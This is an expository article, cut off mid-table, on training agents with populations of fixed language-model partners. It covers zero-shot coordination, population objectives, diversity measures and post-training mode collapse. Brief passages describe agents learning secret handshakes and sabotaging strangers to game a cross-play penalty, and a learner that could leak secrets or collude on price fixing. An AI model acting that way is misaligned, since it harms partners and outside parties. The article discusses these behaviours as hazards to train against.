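# Building partner populations from fixed pretrained language models

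## What a partner population is for

A partner population is the set of agents that a learning agent practices with while training for a task it will later do with others. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn together by trial and reward. Researchers in that field found that an agent trained with a single partner picks up that partner's habits and then does badly with anyone else, so they began training many different partners for the agent to practice with. Few groups can afford to do that from scratch with large language models. It is cheaper to build the population from existing models and check that they behave differently from one another.

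A small game called Cat & Dog shows what goes wrong with one partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test language models. One player, Alice, sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and her teammate, Bob, has to guess which it is. They share the score, which is 10 points for a right guess and minus 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, and Bob sees the light. Or she can remove a wall, which takes 5 points off the score but lets Bob see the animal. Either player can also quit for a point or less.

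Two conventions work perfectly here, since "light on" can mean either cat or dog. Each earns 10 points every time if both players follow it, and the rules favor neither. An agent that trains with a copy of itself (self-play) will settle on one of them because 10 points is more than the 5 left after the deduction for the wall, but which one it settles on is more or less an accident. If it is then paired with an agent that settled on the opposite convention, every guess will be wrong.

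*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) had already measured this failure in trained agents. In its game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents scored the full 1.0 with themselves but failed completely with agents from separate training runs. Players who haven't trained together do best with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out. If they pick at random among the other nine, they match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11.

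Language models can fail at Cat & Dog when they haven't been trained on it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for cat, so it scored well when paired with itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob in one recorded game, read the same light as dog and described that as the natural convention. When different models played together, their scores fell well below the safe 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the cautious policy. Hayler and colleagues report no reliable gain from greater capability, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol paid to remove the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

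### The terms and the objective

The learner is the agent being trained. A partner is a complete policy that the learner interacts with, where a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. A language model's policy depends on its weights, prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software. Changing any of these may change its actions, so the result counts as a different partner. A partner need not be a large model. In ad hoc teamwork, which studies how agents join unfamiliar teams, teammates are often simple scripts or frozen policies, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) explains. That research assumes a shared goal, but studying the safety questions below also requires partners that bargain or compete.

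Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner not encountered in training, without further learning. Hu and colleagues used the term for a narrower problem, in which independent designers agree on a learning rule beforehand and every agent is prepared for unfamiliar partners. The broader definition is the useful one when the partner could be a model built by anyone.

The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents that did not train together and records their joint score, swapping roles where the roles differ. Many studies pair runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that such agents share an architecture and may share hidden assumptions about each other. A stricter test uses held-out partners, which the experimenter keeps out of training.

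A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given partner, or against a given mix of partners. Population training looks for a best response to the mix. Write *J*(π, π<sub>i</sub>) for the expected score when learner π plays with partner π<sub>i</sub>. With *n* fixed partners and an equal chance of drawing each, the population-play objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\pi_i).$$

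(Some papers use "population play" for a different scheme, in which all the agents train together and none stays fixed.)

Cat & Dog shows the benefit of this objective. Suppose the learner plays Alice, and each of ten partners follows one of the two light conventions and guesses correctly once the wall is gone. If the partners split five and five, a learner that signals with the light earns 10 with half of them and loses 10 with the rest, for an average of zero. Removing the wall earns 5 with every partner. The best response to the population is therefore to remove the wall, which self-play would never teach.

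Now suppose eight of the ten partners share a convention. Signaling in that convention averages 6 points, more than the safe 5, so a learner that maximizes the average goes back to signaling and loses 10 points in every game with the other two. Signaling has the higher average whenever more than three quarters of the partners share a convention. The learner can therefore have a good average score and still fail completely with particular partners, and a population like this one trains much the same learner as self-play.

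Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, also object to averages, because the learner exploits the easy partners, where returns are high, and neglects the hard ones. They draw a partner more often when the learner's current score with it is low. Taken to its limit, this maximizes the learner's score with its worst partner, which brings back the wall in the eight-to-two example. However, one partner that sabotages every game can set the minimum, and then the learner's scores with the others have no effect on the objective.

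Varied partners do not help the learner in every game, either. If the lever game has nine self-play partners, one for each 1-point lever, the learner can match only one in nine of them, and none pulls the 0.9 lever. A population helps when a safe option works with all of its members, or when the game lasts long enough for the learner to see which convention its partner follows.

### How reinforcement learning builds populations

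The early methods differ mainly in where the partners' variety comes from. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used the simplest method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in random seed and kept three checkpoints (saved copies) of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and finished. The different seeds produced different conventions, and the checkpoints added different levels of skill. They froze all 96 partners and trained the learner as a best response to them, so only the learner could adapt.

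The test used a simulator based on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks fetch ingredients, make soup and deliver it. With a model of human play as the partner, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the training population included weaker, partly trained checkpoints, and 4.7 when it held only finished agents. With an untrained partner, removing the checkpoints cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. At least in this game, including checkpoints helped more than varying the partners' network design, which raised deliveries with the human model from 4.7 to 7.0 without checkpoints but added nothing with them.

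Zhao and colleagues' Maximum Entropy Population-based Training rewards variety directly. It averages the action probabilities of all partners in a situation and adds a bonus for the entropy of that average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over actions. A partner therefore gets a larger reward for actions that are rare in the population as a whole. At the largest bonus tested, the population's entropy rose from 0.99 to 1.79 in one kitchen layout but only from 0.88 to 1.00 in another. The bonus does not distinguish differences between partners from randomness within each partner. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy is the same as that of two partners that each choose by coin toss. Only the first pair gives the learner distinct habits to recognize, so a measure of difference between partners has to separate the two cases.

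*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduces CoMeDi, which measures the difference between conventions by their results instead of their actions. Two cooks who walk different routes to the same pot act differently at every step, yet either could replace the other without harm. CoMeDi therefore trains conventions one at a time, rewarding each new one for a high score with itself and penalizing it for its cross-play score with the most compatible earlier convention.

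An agent can avoid the penalty on high cross-play scores without learning a new underlying strategy. It learns a "handshake", such as putting a plate in an odd place, and then ruins the game if its partner does not respond. Sarkar and colleagues counter this with mixed-play, in which games start with a random stretch of self-play and cross-play moves, then switch to ordinary self-play without notice. The agent can then no longer infer from a missing handshake that sabotage will be rewarded.

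In CoMeDi's user study, a learner trained on its conventions outscored both the self-play baseline and a baseline whose partners merely acted differently from one another. CoMeDi did worse in a later test. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used a kitchen where players could make onion or tomato soup, and where mixing the two strategies could leave the game permanently stuck. CoMeDi's population ended up with no tomato strategies, and learners trained with it played poorly with people. Penalizing cross-play therefore does not guarantee that a population covers what unfamiliar partners will do.

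Population training remains common in 2026; *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) says most methods for creating robust agents use it. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues), a 2025 preprint that appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, drops the stored population. Its method makes each partner as needed by mixing the learner's current policy with random play. The share of random play varies from none to all, and some partners also get a lasting preference for certain actions. The learner plays several trial games with each candidate, and the method keeps the candidates whose scores vary most from game to game, because the learner has little left to learn from a partner with whom it always fails or always succeeds.

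In the preprint's Overcooked tests, the method averaged 94.4 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 67.8 for Maximum Entropy Population-based Training and 45.2 for Fictitious Co-Play. Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran the baselines themselves. The method still averaged 90.0 without selection by variance, so that selection accounted for only a small part of the lead. The 2026 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* adds a foraging game and again reports strong results.

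It is less clear that noise supplies new conventions. Suppose a partner in the lever game follows the learner's policy half the time and plays uniformly at random the other half. The partner still pulls the learner's chosen lever 55 percent of the time and each other lever 5 percent, so the learner still does best by pulling that lever.

### What fixed weights leave open

All four methods update the learner. They differ in how much training each partner needs.

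| Method | What makes the partners differ | Gradient updates to the partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | Random seeds and saved checkpoints | A full self-play run per seed; the checkpoints cost nothing extra |
| Maximum Entropy Population-based Training | A bonus for actions rare in the population | Every partner, with the bonus in its reward |
| CoMeDi | A penalty for scoring well with earlier conventions | Every partner in turn, plus games against all earlier ones |
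| Unsupervised Partner Design | Random play and action preferences mixed into the learner's policy | None beyond the learner's own training |

An experimenter who uses fixed language models gives up the updates in the first three rows. The best-response stage does not change, because Fictitious Co-Play freezes its partners anyway. The experimenter can still vary how they sample from a model, what the prompt contains, and which model plays.

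Hayler and colleagues show that prompts and model choice can change play substantially. Renaming the light signals from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue", without changing the payoffs, changed how often several models paid for the wall. So did translating the rules into German. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 that its teammate was an identical copy, its rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 percent to about 5 percent. Repeated sampling can only produce variety that a model's distribution already contains, and in some cases it produced little. Across 100 draws from the same situation, some models turned the light on almost regardless of the animal.

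A small adapter is the halfway option. It adds trained weights to a frozen model, so it needs gradient updates, but only to a small share of the parameters. Hui and colleagues take a related approach in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their partners share one network and differ in small output modules, so each new partner adds a module instead of a whole network.

None of these choices guarantees a varied population. If the partners all inherit one model's dominant behavior, the learner can overfit to it, a failure called simulator collapse.

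### The safety aim

A learner's safety behavior, as well as its coordination, should survive a change of partner. The learner should still protect any confidential information it handles when a new partner asks for it differently, hold to a refusal under pressure, and decline to collude, for example by agreeing with a rival's agent to fix prices. Experiments with the four methods above measured game scores and, in user studies, people's opinions of their teammates, so they do not show that training with a population preserves any of these behaviors. The case for using populations to make safety behavior robust is an argument by analogy.

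The analogy does clearly require the population to contain partners that test the behavior. If no partner ever asks for the secret, the learner gets no practice refusing during training. Including such a partner may not be enough if it is rare. Suppose sharing information freely gains 1 point with each of nineteen harmless partners and loses 10 with one that misuses it. Free sharing then gains 9 points in total across the twenty, so the population-play objective rewards the leak. To prevent this, the designer can draw the testing partner more often, raise the penalty, or set a minimum standard for the learner's behavior with every partner.

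Training a learner not to collude requires changing the reward as well as the partners. If the reward counts only what the two agents gain, the best response to a colluding partner is to collude, and adding more such partners will train the learner to collude better. The reward must also count the harm to anyone outside the deal.

The older aim also conflicts somewhat with this one. Strouse and colleagues froze their partners partly so that the learner would be ready to follow a human's lead. That readiness helps in a cooking game, but it is a weakness when the partner is pressing for a password. If the population contained only partners like that, the learner could do well by refusing everyone. The population therefore also needs ordinary partners with legitimate requests, and some should resemble the dishonest ones closely enough that the learner cannot tell them apart by tone alone.

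## Measuring whether partners behave differently

Two partners can differ in their wording, in the actions they take in the same situation, and in which strategy is the best response to them. Partners that differ in one of these ways may not differ in the others.

Suppose a learner sells used bicycles. The buyer makes an opening offer, the learner names one final price, and the buyer pays it or walks away. The learner's score is the sale price in dollars, or zero if there is no sale. A chatty buyer writes friendly paragraphs and opens at $40, while a terse buyer writes one line and opens at $55. Both will pay up to $70, so the best response to either is to ask for $70. A third buyer sends exactly the same messages as the chatty buyer, including the $40 opening offer, but will pay up to $90, so the best response to it is to ask for $90.

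The best response to each partner matters most for training because the learner is rewarded for finding it. If the same response is best with every partner, the learner can settle on it and ignore who its partner is, much as if it had trained with one partner. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Overcooked. Its self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations came from different random seeds, but the partners mostly fetched onions. Learners trained with them rarely had to fetch onions themselves, and put almost none in the pots when tested with unfamiliar partners.

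Varied wording is still useful because it can teach a learner to treat equivalent partners alike. A learner should refuse both a flatterer and a bully who want a password, but one that has practiced only on flattery may give in to threats. This is a real concern, since Hayler and colleagues found that renaming a signal was enough to change how language models played. But to learn to treat partners differently, the learner needs partners that call for different best responses.

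### Distance between descriptions

The cheapest measure compares texts that describe the partners, such as the persona prompts that define them. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and places texts with similar meanings close together. Teiletche and colleagues scale each vector *e*<sub>k</sub> to length one and average the distance over all pairs of *K* descriptions:

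$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k^{\top}e_\ell)}.$$

Identical descriptions score 0, and descriptions whose vectors are at right angles score about 1.41. The calculation needs one embedding per partner and no gameplay.

The score doesn't measure how partners play. Teiletche and colleagues point out that nonsense descriptions would raise it, so they also have a language model grade each description for realism, relevance and specificity. To check behavior, they record several games with each partner, and a model that reads images and text judges whether the play fits the partner's description. A partner's *adherence* is the share of its games that fit.

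One experiment shows how much the check matters. It compared two populations built from the same descriptions, so the embedding distance was the same for both. In the first, a language model wrote each partner as a program. In the second, it wrote a reward function for each partner, which was then trained by reinforcement learning. Adherence averaged 0.66 for the programs and 0.43 for the trained partners, and in a foraging game the scores were 0.61 and 0.13. Learners that practiced with the programs scored higher in all four games.

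Embedding distance did rise along with results in another of their experiments. Going from one distinct Overcooked partner to four raised the distance between the partners' descriptions from 0 to 0.51. Learners that had practiced with only one or two distinct partners scored about zero with their worst unfamiliar partner, and those with three or more did much better. But the number of distinct partners also rose, and that alone could explain the improvement.

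### Differences in action

Comparing actions fairly requires putting every partner in the same situation. Otherwise, two partners may seem to act differently only because their games went differently. With language models, the experimenter can save a game transcript up to the moment of a decision, give it to each partner, and sample the next action several times. These saved transcripts are called *matched histories*. However, a transcript contains some other partner's earlier messages, and a language model may imitate them instead of playing as it normally would.

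McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced an early general measure of this kind, *expected action variation*. It uses the total variation distance between two partners' action probabilities in a situation *s*,

$$\mathrm{TV}_{ij}(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi_i(a\mid s)-\pi_j(a\mid s)\big|,$$

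averaged over pairs of partners and over situations. The result runs from 0, when all partners act alike, to 1, when no two ever choose the same action.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of one to eight agents (up to sixteen in one game) and found that larger populations had more action variation in all four games. Learners from larger populations did better in only two of the games, Overcooked and Capture the Flag (a team contest), where the biggest gain came from adding a second agent. In the other two, an apple-harvesting game and a traffic game, population size made no significant difference to rewards. Teiletche and colleagues cite the paper for the general claim that population play depends on diversity, which is broader than its results support.

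Many researchers use entropy instead. For action probabilities *p*(*a*), it is *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*a*), in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. The entropy of a whole population's actions has the same flaw as the bonus in Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, because it counts each partner's own randomness. Subtracting that randomness leaves the between-partner information:

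$$I(s)=H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where π̄ is the average of the *n* partners' action probabilities. The first term is the pooled entropy and the second is the average within-partner entropy. The difference is how much an observer learns about the action, on average, from knowing which partner took it. Raising 2 to the power *I* converts the bits into an effective number of partners, meaning how many equally common partners with entirely different actions would give the same information.

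Two populations of ten partners show why the subtraction matters. In each of ten rounds, the partner and the learner each choose A or B, and the learner scores a point if their choices match. In population X, every partner chooses A with probability 0.9 in every round. In population Y, nine partners always choose A and one always chooses B.

| | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled entropy | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
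| Average within-partner entropy | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| Between-partner information | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| Effective number of partners | 1 | 1.4 |
| Average score, always playing A | 9 | 9 |
| Average score, playing A and then copying the partner's last move | 8.28 | 9.9 |

The two populations produce A equally often, so pooled entropy cannot separate them. A learner that always plays A cannot separate them either, because it averages 9 out of 10 in both. A learner that copies its partner's last move scores differently in each, because adapting to the partner helps only in Y. In X, the partner's last move doesn't help predict the next one, so the copier sometimes plays B for no benefit. It matches with probability 0.9 in the first round and 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²) in each of the other nine, for an expected total of 8.28. In Y, the copier scores 10 with each of the nine A partners and 9 with the B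 partner, where it misses only the first round, for an average of 9.9.

Expected action variation can also separate the populations if its formula is applied strictly, since total variation distance averages 0 over pairs in X and 0.2 over pairs in Y. McKee and colleagues also describe the measure informally as the probability that two randomly chosen agents will act differently in the same state. By that definition, X scores 0.18, almost the same as Y, because two identical but random partners often choose different actions by chance. The two definitions give the same score when partners are deterministic, but language models usually aren't.

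With two actions, one situation can give at most 1 bit of information about which partner is playing, so the effective number of partners cannot exceed 2, even in a population of a hundred. Partners that act alike in one situation may also act differently in another, so an average over single situations understates what an observer could learn from a whole game.

Small samples cause the opposite error. With 20 samples from each of ten identical partners and two possible actions, chance differences add about 0.03 bits to the measured information. A good safeguard is to shuffle the partner labels many times, recompute the information each time, and check whether the real value is well above the shuffled ones.

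Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, computed between-partner information for four populations of eight Overcooked agents. They found, for example, that when standing below a pot with an onion in one kitchen, some partners prefer to walk left while others prefer to go up and use the pot. They also reported the same measure for the most similar pair in each population, because a high average can hide near-duplicates.

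| Population | Between-partner information, all five kitchens | Most similar pair in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |
| Maximum Entropy Population-based Training | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 0.299 | 0.089 |

In the kitchen where Maximum Entropy Population-based Training produced two nearly identical partners, its information was 0.200, lower than the 0.281 of Fictitious Co-Play, which has no bonus for variety.

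Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, produced the learner that scored highest with unfamiliar agents and with people, even though its population had the lowest between-partner information of the four. A population with more between-partner information therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better learner. The result doesn't show that diversity is useless, because the method also trains across many kitchen layouts and has the learner predict what will happen next.

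One reason is that the measure depends on which situations go into the average. Zhang and colleagues used situations from the partners' own self-play games, which a learner may seldom reach. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) instead takes histories τ from games between the learner π and its training partner π<sub>1</sub>, and counts how often a new partner π<sub>2</sub> would make the same move as π<sub>1</sub>:

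$$S_\pi(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\pi,\pi_1)}\big[\pi_1(\tau)=\pi_2(\tau)\big].$$

This similarity had a strong linear correlation with the learner's score with the new partner. Measuring it requires a trained learner, so it is better for explaining a result than for choosing a population beforehand.

The other reason is that actions differ in importance. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can have identical outcomes, which is the problem CoMeDi was built to avoid. The bicycle sale has the reverse problem, because a rare difference in actions is important. The chatty and richer buyers act differently only when the final price is between $71 and $90, but that difference determines the right price. If one in fifty tested situations falls in that range, the information that distinguishes the two buyers averages 0.02 bits, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

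### Cross-play and best responses

A cross-play matrix measures results directly, with each entry *M*<sub>ij</sub> = *J*(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>j</sub>) giving the expected score when partner *i* plays with partner *j*. If two partners get the same scores in every pairing, either can usually replace the other.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Two cooks who only fetch onions will score nothing together, even though both need the same kind of teammate, one who plates and serves the soup. A low score can also come from a partner that plays badly with everyone, or from one that sabotages strangers on purpose.

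It is more informative to pair each partner with the best responses to all the others. Let *R*<sub>ij</sub> be the score when the best response to partner *i* plays with partner *j*. The loss from using the wrong response is then *R*<sub>jj</sub> − *R*<sub>ij</sub>. For the three buyers, the scores are:

| Learner's policy | Chatty buyer | Terse buyer | Richer buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the chatty buyer: ask $70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
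| Best response to the terse buyer: ask $70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Best response to the richer buyer: ask $90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The first two rows are the same, so the chatty and terse buyers count as one kind of partner for training. Treating the richer buyer like the others costs $20, but the opposite mistake costs $70.

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) builds a training objective from these scores. The objective favors partners whose best responses do not work well with one another, which should keep out partners that differ only superficially. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, extend this idea by asking which best responses a learner needs to handle any partner the environment allows. They argue that earlier diversity measures, which rest on rules of thumb,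 do not always make the learner as robust as it could be.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, compare what the best responses do instead of what they score. They count events in each best response's games, such as picking up a plate, and put the counts in a vector θ<sub>i</sub>. The best-response diversity of *m* partners is

$$\mathrm{BR\text{-}Div}=\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j .$$

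The determinant grows as the vectors point in more different directions. For two vectors of length one, it is 1 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are identical. A single exact duplicate therefore reduces the whole population's score to zero, as does having more partners than kinds of event. The same formula applied to the partners' own event counts gives *partner diversity*. When *ZSC-Eval* chose test partners from a pool, selecting for partner diversity produced less varied best responses than selecting for varied best responses directly. This is partly true by construction, but it confirms that varied partners can have similar best responses.

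*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) still uses this measure to choose 12 test partners per kitchen layout from as many as 60 candidates. The measure's weak point is the choice of events, because two best responses can have different event counts and still be interchangeable.

None of these measures shows whether a learner can identify its partner in time to adapt to it. The chatty and richer buyers send the same messages until after the learner names its price. If the two buyers are equally common, asking for $70 earns $70 on average and asking for $90 earns $45, so the learner should ask both for $70. Best-response diversity would count the richer buyer as a valuable addition, even though adding it wouldn't change what the learner does.

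The computation required is the larger obstacle. The table below assumes ten partners, 200 matched histories, 20 samples from each partner per history, and 100 games per pairing.

| Measure | Work required |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 10 short texts to embed |
| Between-partner information | 40,000 sampled actions |
| Cross-play among the partners | 5,500 games, if the roles are interchangeable |
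| Best responses against every partner | 10 training runs, then 10,000 games |

Small game-playing networks can train quickly enough for the last row to be practical. With a language model as the learner, ten extra training runs could take more compute than the run the population is meant for. A fixed set of simple test policies, such as one that always asks $70 and one that always asks $90, takes less compute. If different test policies do best with different partners, the best response depends on the partner. If the same policy always does best, the set may just lack a policy that would reveal a difference between the partners.

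### Specialization and overfitness

*Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2024) defines three measures of a partner population. The first two use a characteristic *x* of a finished game, such as the recipe the cooks completed in the paper's version of Overcooked. *Diversity* is the entropy of *x* across the population. *Specialization* is the negative of the average entropy of *x* within each partner's games, so partners that always make the same dish score highest. *Overfitness* is one minus the partners' success rate with an "oracle generalist", an agent that can cooperate with every sensible style of play.

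Adding diversity and specialization gives *H*(*x*) minus the average within-partner entropy, which is the between-partner information computed on recipes instead of single actions. If *x* were the choice of A or B, populations X and Y would have equal diversity, but specialization would be −0.469 in X and 0 in Y. Using recipes avoids counting two routes to the same pot as a difference. However, someone has to decide in advance which outcomes matter, and a measure based on recipes will miss differences between partners that make the same soup in incompatible ways.

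Overfitness measures a failure that the other two quantities do not. Charakorn and colleagues found that minimizing cross-play scores produced diverse, specialized partners that often would not cooperate even with a capable stranger. Learners trained with overfit or unspecialized partners were less robust. Mixed-play, CoMeDi's remedy for sabotage, reduced overfitness but sometimes reduced specialization too. Training new partners to copy the old ones' specialized behavior, while rewarding successful cooperation, worked better and removed the overfitness.

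In Zhang and colleagues' later tests, CoMeDi's population had the most between-partner information of the four, which suggests that the worry about mixed-play may be less general. They measured actions in a different version of the game, though, so the results don't directly conflict. For language-model partners, overfitness is hard to compute as defined because it requires an oracle generalist, which the training is supposed to produce. Testing a partner with a few strong, varied teammates can give a rough estimate. A partner that fails with all of them is worth examining before it is added to the population.

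### Varied text, unvaried behavior

Language models add a problem that game-playing networks don't have. They often write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can vary a great deal without affecting what they do. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes agents whose reasoning drifts toward generic templates during training. The wording still changes from sample to sample, so entropy stays high, but the reasoning no longer depends on the problem the agent is given.

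Their diagnosis uses the same arithmetic as between-partner information, with inputs in place of partners. For an input *X* and a reasoning text *Z*,

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

*I*(*X*;*Z*) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input it answers. In a failure called template collapse, *I*(*X*;*Z*) falls while the variety among answers to the same input stays high.

Wang, Gui and colleagues' fuller account, *RAGEN-2* (2026), estimates how much an agent's reasoning depends on its input. It computes how likely the model would be to write each reasoning text after each prompt in a batch, then counts how often the prompt that actually produced the text gives the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, guessing would succeed 1.56 percent of the time, and agents in template collapse fall toward that level. In training runs, this kind of measure fell before task performance did. Across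 runs with different training settings, the best version had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. These correlations are modest, but they are enough to make high entropy a poor sign of healthy reasoning.

The same test can be applied to a population by trying to identify which partner produced a given game. With ten equally common partners, random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The test should use only the actions, since a model's favorite phrases can identify it even when it plays exactly like the others. For example, a partner with a pirate persona is easy to recognize from its messages but may make the same offers as the unprompted model.

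A last check, after training, is whether the learner itself treats partners differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how much information their learner's action carried about its partner's level of training, in situations the learner had reached with weak, middling and strong partners alike. In all five kitchens, the value was higher than when the partner labels were shuffled. In one kitchen, the learner held an onion and could add it to a pot with two onions or a pot with one. With a strong partner, it tended to use the emptier pot, apparently leaving the other for its partner to fill. It more often filled the nearly full pot itself when its partner was weak, so that the soup would start cooking.

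## How post-training narrows a model, and what sampling can recover

The easiest way to build a partner population is to sample one language model many times. How varied the population can be depends on the model's training. Pretraining on a very large corpus produces a base model that predicts text. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, usually in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Preference tuning trains it to produce the kind of answer that raters picked over an alternative. Reinforcement learning rewards it for results, such as a correct solution to a math problem.

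Post-training makes a model a more capable partner but usually a more predictable one. Its outputs concentrate on a few typical answers even when others would be just as acceptable, a pattern researchers call mode collapse. An experimenter who runs a hundred episodes with a collapsed model may get nearly the same behavior in all of them.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the raters. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this taste, the reward that a model learns from their choices will include a bonus for typical text. A base model supplies a measure of typicality, because it gives typical text a higher probability. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the reward becomes

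$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\epsilon(x).$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the real quality of the response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Preference tuning looks for a policy with a high reward that stays close to the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

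The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution to this problem has a standard form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The next step is to substitute the biased reward. The exponential of (α/β) log π<sub>ref</sub> is just π<sub>ref</sub> to the power α/β, and it multiplies the π<sub>ref</sub> already there. The noise term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The result is

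$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive bias makes the exponent γ larger than 1. A stronger bias or a weaker penalty raises it further.

Suppose a base model picks one of two equally good actions with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.343 and 0.027, which become about 0.93 and 0.07 when rescaled to sum to 1. In ten games, the base model takes the rarer action about three times on average, and the tuned model takes it less than once.

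Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those datasets used GPT-4 as the rater, so the bias may not be limited to human raters.

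This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much sharpening it causes. The estimates of α come from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, that gives an exponent of about 1.06, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7. The measured bias may therefore be too weak to explain a severe collapse in long answers.

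An experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* itself gives another reason for doubt. It measured how much poems by Tulu 3, an openly documented 70-billion-parameter model, differed from one another at each stage of training. The diversity score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference tuning. About 70 percent of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had learned from raters' choices between answers.

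### Which stage and which data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked at the stages in more detail. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released both the training data and the checkpoints from each stage. One version was the base model, and the others came from three lineages:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning.
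- **Instruct** went through the same three stages with broader data, including answers from several GPT models and no written reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included math, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues embedded the answers and averaged the distance between them. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100.

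| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

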